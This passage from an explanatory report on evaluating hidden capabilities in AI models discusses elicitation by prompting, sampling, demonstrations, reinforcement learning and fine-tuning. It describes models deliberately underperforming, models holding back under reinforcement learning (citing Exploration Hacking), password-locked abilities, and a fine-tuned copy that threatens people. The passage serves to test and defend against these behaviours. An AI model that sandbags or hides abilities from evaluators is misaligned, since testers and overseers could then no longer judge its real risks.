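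The source of the ability still has some effect on the decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, although a skilled person could train the model and share it with novices. If the same data would teach the ability to any open model, withholding this one would achieve little. Testers could check this by giving rival models the same training, but Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do so.

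The distinction between a taught ability and a hidden one matters much more when the question is what a deployed model will do by itself. If nobody outside the company can train the model, an ability that exists only in the testers' copy poses no direct danger to the public. Similarly for tendencies, if a copy starts threatening people after training on insecure code, that doesn't show that the deployed model will. A developer that mistakes a taught ability for a hidden one might withhold a harmless model, or suspect it of underperforming on purpose when it lacked the skill.

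Many models fall between these cases because customers can fine-tune them through the developer's service or someone might steal the weights. The developer then needs two results, one for the model as deployed and one for what further training could add.

Testers can partly separate the two errors by changing one thing at a time. Wallace and colleagues reported results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, which shows how much of the improvement came without specialist training. A control model, like the one in the story experiment, would show how much a model learns from the specialist examples.

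The training method matters too. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to hold back kept doing so under reinforcement learning, but supervised examples quickly restored their ability. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and tried supervised fine-tuning only for cybersecurity, so their biology result does not fully exclude a hidden ability that supervised examples might have restored.

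The table shows what testers can conclude when each method finds nothing, assuming that the test measures the right ability and has enough questions.

| Method that found nothing | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Frequent success on the prompts tried | Rare successes, refusals and abilities that need a different prompt |
| Heavy sampling | A success rate above about $3/n$ on a prompt after $n$ failures | Rarer successes, other prompts and abilities that a little training would bring out |
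| A few demonstrations | An ability that those examples would readily unlock, as with most simple password locks | Harder locks, poor demonstrations and skills that need more examples |
| Reinforcement learning | An ability that showed up often enough in training for rewards to strengthen it | Successes too rare to find, missing facts and a model that holds back |
| Large-scale training | That an attacker with similar data, methods and budget would probably reach the tested level | Better data or methods, larger budgets and new tools |
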